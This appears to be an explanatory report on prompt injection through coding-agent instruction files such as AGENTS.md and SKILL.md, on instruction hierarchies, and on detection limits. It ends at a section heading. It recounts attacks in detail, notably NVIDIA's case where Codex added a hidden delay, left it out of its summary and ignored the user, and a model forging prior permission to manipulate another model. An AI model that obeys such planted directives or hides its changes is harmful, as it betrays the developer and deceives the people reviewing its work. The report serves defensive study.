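# Can Coding Agents Tell Genuine Project Instructions from Malicious Ones in the Same File?

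## What are project instruction files, and how can an attacker write in them?

A coding agent is a language model that carries out a developer's request by reading a repository, editing files and running commands. A repository is a software project's folder of files, together with its history of changes. Examples of coding agents include Anthropic's Claude Code, OpenAI's Codex, GitHub's Copilot coding agent and the agent in the code editor Cursor. The model itself only produces text. Software around it, called the harness, loads files, passes them to the model and executes the model's tool calls, which are requests in a fixed format to read a file, change one or run a command.

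Most of these products look for instruction files, which are text files in a project that contain instructions for agents working there. They usually cover routine details such as which command runs the tests, how many spaces to indent, and where the code for the public interface is. Maintainers write these instructions down once so that nobody has to repeat them in every session, and the agent follows them without further prompting from the developer. Anyone else who can add a line to the file can therefore direct the agent too.

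Genuine guidance is an instruction written or approved by someone with the authority to direct agents in the project. An injected directive is an instruction that someone without that authority put in the file so that the agent would act against the interests of the user or the project. The two can appear on neighbouring lines in the same tone. Whether an agent can follow one and refuse the other depends partly on how the text reaches it.

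### From start-up to tool call

According to Anthropic's documentation, Claude Code assembles its instructions from several files. If a developer starts it in the payments folder of an online shop's repository, the harness collects every CLAUDE.md in that folder and the folders above it, along with any CLAUDE.local.md, a private file that the developer keeps out of the shared project. It adds a personal file from the developer's home directory and, if the employer has installed one, an organisation-wide file. It then joins them all, broadest first, so the file nearest the working folder comes last. A CLAUDE.md can also import other files, which can import further ones, up to four steps deep. The harness asks the developer to approve imports from outside the project the first time it encounters them.

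The joined text goes to the model as a user message after the system prompt (the standing instructions that set up the product). The developer's request also arrives as a user message.

The agent then enters a loop. In each pass, according to *Authority Is Not a String* (Bouras, Dai and Mechtaev, 2026), the model reads everything in its context and proposes a tool call, and the harness executes the call and appends the result to the context. OpenAI's *Unrolling the Codex agent loop* explains that Codex repeats this until the model stops requesting tool calls and writes a message to the user. Every pass adds new text, some of it from further instruction files. Claude Code loads a CLAUDE.md from a subfolder when the agent reads files there. It also re-reads the project's main CLAUDE.md from disk whenever it compacts a long conversation, so a line that somebody adds to that file after launch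 can still enter the context.

OpenAI's *Custom instructions with AGENTS.md* describes how the Codex harness builds a chain of instruction files once per run, starting with a global file in the developer's home directory and then going from the project's root folder down to the current folder. The harness takes at most one file per folder and stops at 32 KiB by default. Files closer to the current folder override earlier ones because they appear later in the combined prompt. An attacker who can place a file deep in the tree can therefore override the files above it.

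Both harnesses select files by name and location, regardless of who wrote each line. The Codex prompt, which OpenAI changed under the heading *prompt to read AGENTS.md files*, describes these files as "a way for humans to give you (the agent) instructions or tips". The model usually cannot verify this because the loaded text normally comes without provenance, a record of who wrote or approved it and how it reached the agent. *How Agentic AI Coding Assistants Become the Attacker's Shell* (Liu, Zhao and colleagues, 2026) goes further, arguing that all inputs enter as one stream with no structural boundary between trusted and untrusted content. That claim is too strong for separate messages, which carry labels for system, user and tool, but it is accurate within a single file, where the maintainer's line and the attacker's line share one label.

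### Which files, and who writes them

AGENTS.md is the common format, meant for any vendor's agent. Claude Code reads CLAUDE.md instead, though Anthropic suggests adding a line to it that imports AGENTS.md if the project already has one. Cursor reads its own rule files, which are .cursorrules and the files in .cursor/rules. A SKILL.md file holds a skill, which OpenAI's *Customization* describes as a way to package reusable workflows and specialist knowledge. A README is older than all of these, and maintainers write it for people.

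| File | Who usually writes it | When its text reaches the model |
|---|---|---|
| AGENTS.md | Maintainers, for any agent | At the start of a run in Codex |
| CLAUDE.md | Maintainers; the developer or employer for personal and company-wide versions | At launch; from subfolders, when the agent reads files there |
| .cursorrules and .cursor/rules | Maintainers, or strangers whose shared file a developer imported | Automatically, as project rules |
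| SKILL.md | Maintainers, or whoever published the skill | When the developer invokes the skill or the model judges it relevant |
| README.md | Maintainers, for human readers | When the agent opens it, or at launch if CLAUDE.md imports it |

According to GitHub's *Copilot coding agent now supports AGENTS.md custom instructions* (2025), the Copilot agent reads AGENTS.md, CLAUDE.md and GEMINI.md as well as GitHub's own formats, so one malicious line can reach the agents of several companies. Large projects also have many files where an attacker could put that line. Lossless Group quotes the AGENTS.md website as counting 88 AGENTS.md files in OpenAI's main repository.

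Developers may not notice when an agent loads these files. In *Takedown*, Lee, Kim and colleagues (2025) examined eight coding agents, which they left anonymous while the vendors dealt with their reports. All eight loaded rule files from the project folder into the model's prompt, and seven did so without notifying the user.

### Indirect prompt injection

Prompt injection means slipping a language model instructions that its user did not intend. It is indirect when the instructions arrive in content the model reads while working rather than in the user's own request. A hostile line in AGENTS.md fits this definition, because the harness fetched the line and the developer typed something else. Lee and colleagues, however, class rule files as a direct channel because the text of these files goes straight into the prompt, and they reserve "indirect" for content such as web pages and source files.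 Their label reflects a real difference, since the agent does not have to open a rule file or come across it by accident.

OpenAI reports in *Designing AI agents to resist prompt injection* (2026) that the most effective real attacks increasingly resemble social engineering, the manipulation of people by plausible pretexts. Instruction files suit this approach well because readers expect them to contain setup steps and mandatory checks. Liu and colleagues note that an attacker can use neutral language to present a command as a routine debugging step.

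Researchers commonly report results as an attack success rate, the share of test runs in which the agent follows the injected directive. Studies differ in what they count as following it. In tests of Cursor (version 1.2.2) and GitHub Copilot (version 1.102), Liu and colleagues loaded a poisoned rule file, gave the assistant an ordinary coding task and recorded the commands it executed. Counting executed commands measures real damage more closely than counting replies in which the model agrees to the attacker's demand.

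### How a hostile line gets in

The simplest way for an attacker to write in an instruction file is through a pull request, a set of changes that a contributor submits for the maintainers to approve. Someone who fixes a real bug can add a sentence to AGENTS.md in the same request, and a reviewer focused on the code may approve it without noticing. Sometimes the attack works even without approval. The harness reads whatever version of the file is in the working folder, so if a maintainer switches to the contributor's version and starts an agent there to review it, the agent loads the added sentence before anyone has accepted it. A developer who clones a stranger's repository is at even greater risk, because the stranger wrote every file in it.

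An attacker who compromises a maintainer's account gains the maintainer's permissions. Any change the attacker then makes to the instruction file carries the maintainer's name, so a check based only on the name would pass it.

Shared rule files and skills bring in text from people outside the project. Liu and colleagues write that publishing a skill takes only a Markdown file and a week-old GitHub account, with no code signing or security review. They cite a February 2026 scan in which the security company Snyk found critical security issues in 13.4% of 3,984 skills from the largest public registries. Those issues include credential theft and ordinary backdoors, so the figure doesn't measure how many skills contain injected directives. However, 91% of the skills Snyk confirmed as malicious combined prompt injection with conventional malware.

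An attacker can also use a dependency, an outside package that the project needs to run. The package's files may already contain hostile text. Lee and colleagues give the example of a third-party module that a project includes as a Git submodule, one repository nested inside another. The package can also run code that writes the instruction file during installation or a build.

These routes don't need the kind of software flaw that vendors fix with patches, because the harness loads AGENTS.md as designed. Liu and colleagues list several such flaws, among them CVE-2025-65099 in Claude Code, where a poisoned project configuration file ran code before the developer saw the dialog asking whether to trust the project. Whether a malicious sentence in AGENTS.md causes harm depends on the model's judgement and on any limits the harness puts on tool calls.

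### NVIDIA's demonstration against Codex

NVIDIA's *Mitigating Indirect AGENTS.md Injection Attacks in Agentic Environments* demonstrates the dependency route from end to end. The company's AI Red Team, which attacks AI systems to find their weaknesses, built a tiny Go program that printed a greeting and made it depend on a malicious library the team had written. The developer asked Codex only to change the greeting. Codex ran the task in an isolated environment with the agent's internet access switched off.

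During the build, the library checked for an environment variable that marks a Codex environment. It did nothing suspicious in an ordinary developer's environment, but inside Codex it wrote a new AGENTS.md that the project's version history did not track. The file contained instructions to add a five-minute delay at the start of the program, omit the delay from every summary and description, and disregard the user's request. It also contained a claim of authority over the user and all other instructions.

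Codex complied, inserting the delay and a code comment aimed at the model that summarises pull requests. The resulting summary did not mention the delay. In NVIDIA's listing of the altered program, the old greeting is still there, so Codex also appears not to have carried out the developer's request. This goes against the convention's own rule, which Lossless Group quotes from the AGENTS.md website, that a user's explicit prompt overrides every AGENTS.md at any level.

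NVIDIA doesn't report the number of runs or the model version, so the case shows that the route worked in mid-2025 but doesn't provide a success rate. The file also contained unsubtle instructions to hide the agent's work and ignore its user, which should be among the easier ones to refuse.

NVIDIA sent its report to OpenAI on July 1, 2025. On July 24, OpenAI asked what the attack added to an ordinary dependency compromise, and whether a reviewer would notice the delay in the diff, the line-by-line display of changes. NVIDIA replied that manual review has limits and that attacks could adapt with the help of AI. On August 19, OpenAI concluded that the attack did not significantly increase the risk already posed by a compromised dependency, and planned no changes. NVIDIA calls this a fair assessment.

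It is hard to disagree with OpenAI's reply as it applies to the demonstration itself, because the program already called the malicious library each time it ran, and the library could have caused a five-minute delay on its own. Using the agent still helps the attacker, because it puts the delay in the project's own source code, through a pull request with an innocent description, and the delay would remain if the maintainers later removed the library. OpenAI's reply also assumes that the attacker can already run code. Someone who slips a sentence into a pull request or publishes a rule file can't do so until an agent makes it possible.

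### What developers say about the standing of these files

Anthropic states that Claude treats CLAUDE.md as context and "not enforced configuration". Claude reads the file and tries to follow it, but strict compliance is not guaranteed, and if two rules conflict, it may pick one arbitrarily. For anything that must or must never happen, Anthropic refers developers to permission settings and to hooks, which are commands that the harness runs at fixed points regardless of the model's output. The warning is mainly about reliability. For example, a line in CLAUDE.md against pushing to the main branch does not stop a push. The warning barely covers hostile authors, and the same documentation lists the writer of CLAUDE.md simply as "You".

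OpenAI addresses trust more directly in the Model Spec, its public statement of how its models should behave. *Our approach to the Model Spec* explains that every instruction has a level of authority, and that the model should follow the higher-level instruction when two conflict. The October 27, 2025 edition ranks OpenAI's fixed rules highest, followed by system, developer and user instructions, and then defaults that context can override (OpenAI, 2025). Tool outputs, file attachments and quoted text have no authority by default, and the model must treat instructions inside them as information. UCSF's *OpenAI Policies & Instructions* links to a later edition, dated December 18, 2025.

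Instruction files are an exception to that default. According to OpenAI, a user who asks a coding assistant to implement a feature implicitly delegates authority to AGENTS and README files and relevant code comments. The model should ignore instructions that clearly have nothing to do with the task, follow those that are clearly intended and low-risk, and ask when an instruction might be intended but could have serious side effects. In other cases, it should act on its best guess and say so prominently. It should also consider where an instruction appears. OpenAI considers an AGENTS.md in the current directory likely more trustworthy than a stray text file in a downloads folder, and would give a random web page no trust.

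These rules fit awkwardly with how harnesses work. Under the Model Spec, plain text in a user message has the user's authority, while a file that the model opens with a tool has none unless an instruction with authority grants it some. Read literally, this would make the authority of the same AGENTS.md depend on whether the harness pasted it into a user message at the start or the agent opened it later, even though its author is the same.

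Bouras and colleagues instead trust the user's request, the developer's system prompt and the user's private settings. They treat everything from the working repository, including AGENTS.md, as untrusted because any contributor can modify it. This rule is safer for granting permissions, but it cannot be used to decide which instructions the agent should follow, because an agent that ignored all untrusted text would ignore the maintainers' instructions as well as the attacker's.

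The Model Spec contains one example of a document that mixes genuine and malicious instructions. A user asks the assistant to follow the security instructions on a company wiki page, where an attacker has added lines that would switch off two-factor authentication and give outside accounts administrative access. OpenAI wants the assistant to point out the suspicious instructions and ask for confirmation before it changes anything, but acknowledges that its production models do not yet fully reflect the Model Spec. Few IT departments would request the changes in this example. An instruction to upload a backup to a named server would be harder to recognize as malicious, because many maintainers have good reason to write one.

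## What would count as telling guidance from an attack?

Suppose a project's maintainers write a line in AGENTS.md telling the agent to run the tests before each commit, and an outsider slips in another line through a pull request, telling the agent to upload a backup of the changed files to a named server. An agent that handles this file well runs the tests and does not upload the backup.

Researchers have studied two abilities that seem useful for telling guidance from an attack: distinguishing instructions from data, and ranking instructions by the authority of their source. A model could do both perfectly and still upload the files, because judging which of two instructions in the same file is genuine is a separate ability.

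### Telling instructions from data

When a user asks a model to summarise an email, the request is an instruction and the email is data. If the email contains a request of its own, the model should summarise that request without carrying it out. *Can LLMs Separate Instructions From Data?* (Zverev, Abdelnabi and colleagues, 2024) measures how well models make this distinction. It treats a language model as a function g(s, d) of a task prompt s and data d, and adds a probe x, a short extra task, to either the prompt or the data. The separation score is the average difference between the two outputs, g(s + x, d) and g(s, x + d). A model that simply concatenated its inputs would produce the same output either way and score 0.

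Nobody can compute that average over all possible outputs, so the researchers built SEP, a dataset of 9,160 items in which a single word in the output shows whether the model carried out the probe. In one item, the task is to classify the sentiment of a text about an unpopular product, and the probe asks for the name for a group of crows. If "murder" appears in the output, the model answered the probe. The practical score takes the items where the word appears when the probe is in the instruction slot, and gives the share of those where the word does not appear when the probe is in the data slot. A utility score gives the share of all items in which the model carries out the probe when it is in the instruction slot, where the model should follow it.

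GPT-4 (the April 2024 version) scored 20.8% when only the division between system prompt and user message separated instructions from data, and 95.3% once the researchers added a prompt explaining which block to obey. Fine-tuning raised the average score of seven smaller open models from 37.5% to 95.5%, but their average utility fell from 67.8% to 50.0%. Those models are long out of date, but *ASIDE* (2025), which proposes an architecture change to keep instructions and data apart, uses the same dataset and protocol.

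The SEP test moves the same words between the instruction slot and the data slot. The two lines in the AGENTS.md file share a slot and differ only in who wrote them. If the file goes in the data slot, a model with a perfect separation score follows neither line, so the tests don't run. If the file goes in the instruction slot, the model follows both. Schmotz, Beurer-Kellner and colleagues (2026) make this point in *SKILL-INJECT* about skills, whose files consist entirely of instructions. They argue that defences that look for instructions inside data don't help there, because the question is whether any of the instructions are bad.

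### Ranking instructions by authority

The levels of authority in OpenAI's Model Spec are an example of an instruction hierarchy. Guo, Ceron Uribe and colleagues (2026), in *IH-Challenge*, state such a ranking as a step-by-step rule based on the role of each message. A model applying their rule starts with the set of all possible responses, B₀, and works down the ranking. For each role i, it considers the set Cᵢ of responses that would satisfy that role's instructions:

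Bᵢ = Bᵢ₋₁ ∩ Cᵢ if the two sets overlap; otherwise Bᵢ = Bᵢ₋₁.

A lower-ranked instruction counts only if the model can follow it without breaking a higher-ranked one. If the system message forbids revealing a PIN and the user asks for it, the model can't follow both instructions, so it ignores the user's request.

Training can strengthen this ability. Guo and colleagues at OpenAI fine-tuned GPT-5-Mini on conflicting instructions that an attacking model kept generating during training. In March 2026, they reported that average robustness, roughly the share of cases in which the higher-ranked instruction prevailed, rose from 84.1% to 94.1% across 16 benchmarks. Against people who adapted their attacks, it rose from 63.8% to 88.2%. The trained model also did better against messages containing a fake system message, a trick similar to the claim of authority in NVIDIA's demonstration.

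Not every model ranks instructions this way. *How Language Models Choose Sides* (2026) reports tests of eight models on conflicts between system and user instructions about format, vocabulary and style. Some models tended to follow the system message, some tended to follow the user, and for others it made no difference which of the two an instruction came from.

Even a model that ranked instructions perfectly would mishandle the two-line AGENTS.md. A harness that pastes the whole file into one message gives both lines the same rank. Cᵢ is then the set of responses that satisfy both lines, which is not empty because an agent can run the tests and upload a backup. The model therefore does both unless a higher-ranked instruction forbids the upload. If the attacker's line instead contradicted the maintainers' line, the formula, read literally, would have the model ignore both. OpenAI gives priority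 to the later of two messages with equal authority, regardless of who wrote them.

Some training methods both rank instructions and separate them from data. *Improving Instruction Hierarchy by Learning from Goal-Goal Conflicts* (2026) describes teaching models to treat high-priority instructions as functions and low-priority ones as data for those functions to process. This makes clear how to treat a malicious web page, which is data, but it would still put an entire instruction file in one class.

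### Judging which line is genuine

Whether an instruction is genuine is separate from whether it is harmful. A maintainer can write a careless line that leaks data, and an outsider can add a useful line that nobody approved. An agent could refuse anything harmful without working out who wrote it. That would be enough for blatant attacks, such as an instruction to encrypt a user's documents and delete the originals, which no maintainer has a good reason to write.

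Dual-use instructions are hard to classify because they are legitimate in one setting and harmful in another. Schmotz and colleagues give the example of a line telling the agent to share a summary with the team through a collaboration tool. This is fine when the agent is editing internal documentation, but it leaks secrets when the agent is working with credentials. The backup line is similar. In their benchmark, whether such an upload is right depends on which of two policies they add to the system prompt.

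Whether an instruction is an attack can also depend on who wrote it. In *Who Is Prompt-Injecting Coding Agents?*, Nakibly and Babo (2026) point out that a project telling its own triage agent to skip an issue is configuring it, while an outsider telling that agent to skip a security check is attacking it. Their census of hidden text on GitHub therefore defines an attack by whom it harms.

*AI Agents May Always Fall for Prompt Injections* (Abdelnabi and Bagdasarian, 2026) gives a short proof that no agent can always get such cases right. Suppose an agent observes exactly the same thing in two situations. The action it is considering is appropriate in the first but not in the second, where an attacker has produced the same appearance. The agent cannot tell the situations apart, so it acts with the same probability p in both. Its chance of carrying out the attack is p, and its chance of blocking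 the legitimate action is 1 − p. These add up to 1, so at least one of them is ½ or more, and training that lowers one raises the other by the same amount.

The proof is narrower than the paper's title suggests because it applies only where such a pair of situations exists. Abdelnabi and Bagdasarian acknowledge that whether one exists depends on what the agent can verify and what the attacker controls. They also argue that the ambiguity will become more common as agents gain autonomy, but this is not part of the theorem.

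Text filters can fail even when the wording differs. Abdelnabi and Bagdasarian wrote 4,200 pairs of business emails, with the two emails in each pair differing by a single clause. One email claims that the user's assistant already has permission to act or cites a policy to that effect, while the other makes a neutral request. They gave the emails, without the user's request, to two versions of Prompt Guard, Meta's prompt injection detector. The detectors scored 0.43 and 0.59 on a measure where 1 is perfect and guessing gives 0.5.

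*Confidently Wrong* (2026) reports a related weakness in three detectors, which gave attack probabilities of 0.070, 0.005 and 0.003 to a harmlessly worded instruction placed inside an ordinary document. One of them, ProtectAI-v2, scored the instruction at 0.523 on its own. With 600 characters of text around it, the score was 0.007 if the text was coherent and 0.600 if it was meaningless padding. This detector apparently reacts in part to whether a sentence looks out of place, and a plausible setup step in AGENTS.md doesn't look out of place. The three detectors are small, specialised classifiers, so their failures don't establish what a frontier model could do with the same text.

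### The limit on judging by text

Most lines fall somewhere between an exact copy of genuine guidance and an obvious attack. A standard result in statistics gives the limit for such cases. Suppose that genuine and malicious lines are equally common, and that an agent has to sort them by their text alone. Let G(x) be the probability that a genuine line has the text x, and M(x) the probability that a malicious line does. The total variation distance between them is

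TV = ½ Σ |G(x) − M(x)|,

where the sum runs over all possible texts. TV is 0 if the two sources produce every text equally often, and 1 if they have no text in common. The lowest error rate that any decision rule can achieve is

(1 − TV)/2.

An agent does best by guessing that a text x came from whichever source produces it more often. The probability that x appears and this guess is wrong is ½ min(G(x), M(x)). Summing min(G(x), M(x)) over all texts gives 1 − TV, so the agent's overall error probability is ½(1 − TV).

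In a simplified example, every line is one of two kinds, routine or upload, and the agent sees only which kind it is. The numbers are illustrative, not measured from real files.

| Source of the line | Routine | Upload | TV from genuine lines | Lowest possible error |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Genuine | 0.9 | 0.1 | | |
| Attacker who mostly asks for uploads | 0.2 | 0.8 | 0.7 | 0.15 |
| Attacker who mostly writes routine-looking lines | 0.8 | 0.2 | 0.1 | 0.45 |

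When the attacker mostly asks for uploads, TV is ½(|0.9 − 0.2| + |0.1 − 0.8|) = 0.7. The best rule is to accept routine lines and reject uploads. It wrongly rejects 10% of genuine lines and accepts 20% of attacks, for an average error of 15%. When the attacker switches to mostly routine-looking lines, the same rule is still the best available, but it accepts 80% of attacks. The average error rises to 45%, barely better than guessing, even though the agent is no worse than before.

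An attacker who copied the maintainers' habits exactly would reduce TV to 0 and raise the error to ½. This is the case of identical observations in Abdelnabi and Bagdasarian's proof. In practice, attackers can only use lines that gain them something. OpenAI describes an attacker as needing both a source (a way to influence the system) and a sink (a capability that becomes dangerous in the wrong context). A rule about indenting with four spaces normally has no sink, but an instruction to run a setup script does, and maintainers write such instructions all the time. Attackers can therefore hide best among dual-use instructions like this one.

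A real agent reads the whole sentence and also recognises its kind. The extra detail can raise TV but cannot lower it, so the true limits for these two attackers could be lower than 0.15 and 0.45.

The assumption that attacks are as common as genuine lines matters more. If only one line in a hundred were malicious, an agent that followed every line would carry out every attack but be wrong only 1% of the time. An agent that rejected uploads would be wrong about 10% of the time in the example with the upload-seeking attacker, because it would reject a tenth of the genuine lines.

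### What else an agent can see

Coding agents can use more than the text of a line to judge it. They have the user's request and any policy in the system prompt, they can see which server the line names, and they can often work out what a command would do. The x in the formula can stand for all of this evidence, in which case two identical sentences may be easy to tell apart.

For example, suppose an agent facing the attacker who writes routine-looking lines could check whether following a line would send data outside the company, including through any script that following the line would run. Suppose 5% of genuine lines and 80% of attacks would do this. Using that check alone, the agent would have an error of (0.05 + 0.20)/2 = 0.125, down from 0.45. These percentages are invented too, but they show how much knowing one consequence of following a line could reduce the error.

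Abdelnabi and Bagdasarian organise this kind of evidence using contextual integrity, Helen Nissenbaum's theory of privacy. Under this theory, whether a flow of information is appropriate depends on who sends it, who receives it, whose information it is, what type it is, and the conditions under which it may be shared. For the backup line, an agent would check who asked for the upload, whether the server belongs to the project, whether the files contain credentials, and whether the user or a company policy authorised the transfer.

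Their experiments, reported in May 2026, suggest that models do use such evidence, though unevenly. In one set of 300 scenarios covering email, code, project management and finance, a user gave the agent permission for a limited type of task, and the agent then received a request outside that scope. With no earlier requests, Claude Sonnet 4.6 carried out 29.9% of the out-of-scope requests, GPT-5.4 36.2% and Gemini 3 Pro 32.2%. After one to ten legitimate requests, the rates fell to 7.0%, 24.5% and 24.2%.

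An explicit policy had a larger effect in another test, which used 100 email threads that each combined an authorised request with an unauthorised one. When the user only described what was allowed, GPT-5.2 carried out the unauthorised request in 65% of the threads, GPT-5.4 in 34% and Claude Sonnet 4.6 in 6%. When the user also said that external messages needed approval, the rate fell to zero for GPT-5.4 and Claude Sonnet 4.6, but GPT-5.2 still broke the rule in 12% of the threads.

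The user's task is a less reliable guide for filtering instruction files than for filtering web pages. *A Sentence Relation-Based Approach to Sanitizing Malicious Instructions* (2026) proposes comparing each sentence of retrieved text with the user's trusted instruction and removing passages that are incompatible with it. This makes sense for a web page, where a sudden request to transfer files has little to do with the user's question. But maintainers write standing rules to cover things that users don't mention. A developer who asks for a bug fix says nothing about tests, licence headers or backups, so a filter strict enough to remove the backup line might also remove the other rules.

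Attackers can also forge context. In a further experiment by Abdelnabi and Bagdasarian, one copy of Claude Sonnet 4.6 wrote emails to make another copy send a message the user had not authorised. The attacking model revised its email after each failure, with up to 15 attempts in each of three separate runs. It succeeded in 96.7% of 150 scenarios, compared with 0.67% for the original emails. Its most common strategy was to invent an earlier message from the user, which the target accepted as the user's permission. Someone who can edit AGENTS.md can invent a company policy or a maintainer's approval in the same way. The most useful evidence is therefore what the attacker can't write, such as the user's actual request or a policy in the system prompt.

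OpenAI compares detecting a malicious input to detecting a lie, often without the necessary context, and relies partly on limiting the harm a successful attack can do. When ChatGPT is about to send information from a conversation to a third party, a safeguard called Safe Url can show the user the information and ask for confirmation, or block the transfer. Asking the user also gets around Abdelnabi and Bagdasarian's theorem, because a truthful answer gives the agent an observation that differs between the two situations. But each question interrupts the user, and an agent that asked about every line would defeat the purpose of writing instructions down.

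### Scoring both kinds of error

Attack success rate measures only half of an agent's ability to tell guidance from an attack. The benign compliance rate measures the other half, as the share of test runs in which the agent follows a genuine instruction when it should. Subtracting the attack success rate from the benign compliance rate gives Youden's J, which the statistician W. J. Youden proposed in 1950 for rating diagnostic tests. A score of 1 means perfect discrimination, and 0 means none.

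J is 0 both for an agent that obeys every line, whose benign compliance rate and attack success rate are both 1, and for an agent that obeys nothing, whose rates are both 0. The agent that obeys nothing would look perfect if attack success rate were the only measure. Guo and colleagues guard against a similar shortcut in training by including some tasks with harmless requests that an attacking model has rewritten to look forbidden. A model that refuses these requests fails.

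If genuine and malicious lines are equally common, the error rate is (1 − J)/2, where J is Youden's J. The bound therefore makes TV the highest J that an agent judging only the text could reach. In the example, that maximum is 0.7 against the attacker who mostly asks for uploads and 0.1 against the one who writes routine-looking lines.

Abdelnabi and Bagdasarian's email experiment contains enough figures to calculate J for two models. They gave each model the same emails under two user requests, one asking only for a summary and the other asking the assistant to reply. On emails that claimed prior authorisation, Llama 3.3 70B sent a message in 97.7% of runs when the user had asked for replies and in 54.0% when the user had asked only for a summary, so its J is about 0.44. SecAlign-70B, a version of Llama fine-tuned to resist prompt injection, sent one in 99.8% and 88.2% of runs respectively,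 so its J is about 0.12.

Because the emails were the same under both requests, a model judging only the emails would have scored 0. Llama's 0.44 must come from its use of the user's request. SecAlign is trained to ignore instructions found in data, yet it discriminated less well than the model it was built from. Abdelnabi and Bagdasarian suggest that the training may have targeted the typical wording of injections, or been designed for a simpler setting in which the assistant should never act on outside content. Neither model is close to the current frontier, and the test used an inbox rather than a repository, but the result suggests that progress on separating instructions from data may not carry over to telling guidance from attacks.

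Agents with the same J can also differ in ways that matter to users. An agent that follows every genuine instruction and half of the malicious ones scores 0.5, as does one that follows half of the genuine instructions and no malicious ones. A bank would probably prefer the second agent, while a hobbyist whose machine holds nothing worth stealing might prefer the first. A report is therefore more useful if it gives both rates alongside J.

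The score also depends on which lines the test compares. If the genuine lines are about indentation and the malicious ones call for ransomware, an agent that refuses anything dangerous-looking will score close to 1 without judging who wrote each line. The test would be much harder if the file had two lines about backups, one from a maintainer and one from an attacker.

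## Do models judge an instruction by its source or by how it sounds?

A language model receives its input as one sequence of tokens, the short pieces of text it works with. The system prompt, the developer's request, the contents of AGENTS.md and the output of the last command are all in that sequence. To separate them, the software around the model marks the start and end of each message with role tags, which label the message with a role such as system, user, assistant or tool. Models that reason before they answer have another tag for their reasoning.

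The application sets these tags, so an attacker who can only write inside a message can't change its official role. But a tag records the channel a text came through, not its author. In OpenAI's Model Spec, the user role carries what people type and also serves as "a catch-all for data we want to provide to the model". Codex uses the role in this second way. According to *IH-Benchmark and the Instruction Hierarchy Gap* (Vaughan, 2026), Codex puts each AGENTS.md in its own user message, while files that the agent reads through tools get the lowest rank.

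Developers train models to rank instructions by these tags. Experiments on the internal workings of several models suggest that a text's wording, which the attacker controls, often affects how the model classifies the text more than its tag does.

### Training models to rank by tag

In *The Instruction Hierarchy*, Wallace, Xiao and colleagues (2024) at OpenAI compared the language models of the time to an operating system that runs every program with full privileges. As a remedy, they proposed ranking system messages above user messages, and user messages above tool outputs. They called a lower-ranked instruction aligned if it fitted the higher-ranked ones, and misaligned if it opposed them or was unrelated to them.

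The researchers generated training examples of both aligned and misaligned instructions. For aligned instructions, they split a request, such as "write a 20-line poem in Spanish", into pieces, placed the pieces at different ranks and trained the model to answer as if it had received the whole request at once. For misaligned instructions, they trained it to answer as if it had never seen the lower-ranked text. A second model, rewarded for misleading the first, wrote the instructions that the researchers hid in search results.

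After this training, GPT-3.5 Turbo's robustness rose by up to 63% on the main attack tests and by up to 34% on kinds of attack left out of the training data. Describing the ranking in a system message alone was much less effective. The trained model also refused harmless requests more often in two tests designed to contain requests that resemble attacks.

Wallace and colleagues used a cruder rule for web pages and tool outputs, treating every instruction in them as misaligned. A coding agent that had learned this rule perfectly would ignore both the maintainers' and the attacker's instructions in a SKILL.md it opened with a tool. The researchers identified this as something to refine, and the Model Spec now lets a user's request delegate authority to such files.

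In an early test outside the laboratory, the security researcher Johann Rehberger found in 2024 that gpt-4o-mini's instruction hierarchy had little effect on common injections (Willison, *Breaking Instruction Hierarchy in OpenAI's gpt-4o-mini*). He advised developers not to rely on system instructions alone to protect data or control sensitive tools.

Training has improved since then. In 2026, Guo and colleagues trained GPT-5-Mini against an attacking model that could test each message on the current version of GPT-5-Mini and revise it within a fixed number of attempts. The trained model resisted every attack in OpenAI's internal prompt injection test, up from 44%, but its score on the public CyberSecEval 2 benchmark rose only from 88% to 91%. The internal test used a fixed set of attacks. When the researchers instead trained an attacking model against the finished GPT-5-Mini, the attacker's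 success rate climbed steadily. Human attackers averaged 52 attempts per task, up from 33 against the original model, and adding a second copy of the model to check each response cut these attackers' success rate from 11.7% to 7.1%.

Other models still rank instructions badly without extra help. *Steering Instruction Hierarchies at Inference Time* (Zeng, Lee and colleagues, July 2026) reported that models with 7 to 70 billion parameters satisfied the higher-ranked instruction less than 18% of the time in controlled tests of role conflicts. The paper's method finds the parts of the model where lower-ranked text has too much influence, then strengthens the stored signals from the higher-ranked text and weakens those from the conflicting text. This raised the figure to as much as 92% without any training.

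*Training LLMs to Enforce Multi-Level Instruction Hierarchies via Gravity-Weighted Direct Preference Optimization* (2026) sets out a finer ranking with five levels, including one for each user's configuration, which gives ten pairs of levels that can conflict. But its priority rule, like the one Guo and colleagues used, settles only conflicts between levels. Guo and colleagues put the attack only in lower-ranked messages so that a short program could grade each response against the higher-ranked instruction. This makes the grading reliable, but it leaves out cases where two lines have the same rank and one is malicious.

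### Reading the role inside the model

A model that follows a command hidden in a web page may not have identified the text as coming from a tool, or may have done so and followed the command anyway. Its output looks the same in both cases, so *Prompt Injection as Role Confusion* (Ye, Cui and Hadfield-Menell, 2026) examines hidden states, the lists of numbers that a model computes for each token.

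They used linear probes, which are simple classifiers trained on those numbers. Training the probes on ordinary conversations would have given a misleading result, because user messages carry the user tag and also sound like something a user would write. A probe could learn to recognise questions and requests without learning anything about tags.

To avoid this, Ye and colleagues took neutral passages from large collections of web text and wrapped each passage in five different tags in turn: system, user, reasoning, assistant and tool. With the words held constant, the only thing left for a probe to learn was the effect of the tag on the hidden states. They used 1,250 text sequences per model and trained a probe at each layer. For a token t with hidden state hₜ, the probe gives a probability for each role, and the researchers define

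Userness(t) = P(user | hₜ),

with corresponding scores for the other roles. The score for the model's own reasoning is called CoTness, after "chain of thought".

The researchers first applied the probes to a short conversation about gardening, using OpenAI's open-weight model gpt-oss-20b. With the correct tags in place, the model's reasoning averaged 85% CoTness, compared with 3% for the user's text and 5% for the assistant's answers. The probes had not been trained on conversations, so this suggests that they had learned something general about roles.

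The researchers then removed all the tags, and the reasoning still scored 83% CoTness. When they wrapped the entire conversation in user tags, the reasoning scored 85% CoTness and only 2% Userness, so its style affected the scores more than its tag did.

The same thing happened with text that sounds like a user but arrives from a tool, the combination that matters most for agents. Ye and colleagues took 200 real conversations and measured the user's text under the user tag and then under the tool tag in gpt-oss-20b, gpt-oss-120b, Nemotron-3 and Qwen3-30B-A3B. Under the tool tag, Userness stayed between 76% and 88%, and Toolness never exceeded 20%. Userness would have fallen to about zero if the tags had determined how the models read the text.

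Ye and colleagues conclude that the boundary between roles "does not exist in latent space", meaning in the model's internal representations. Their figures support a slightly weaker claim. In one of the four models, Userness fell from 99.7% under the user tag to 87.6% under the tool tag, so the tag had some effect. A linear probe also detects only the signal it was trained to find, and a model could represent the tag in some other form. The experiment does show that style and tags affect the same internal signal, and that style usually has the larger effect.

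### From confusion to successful attacks

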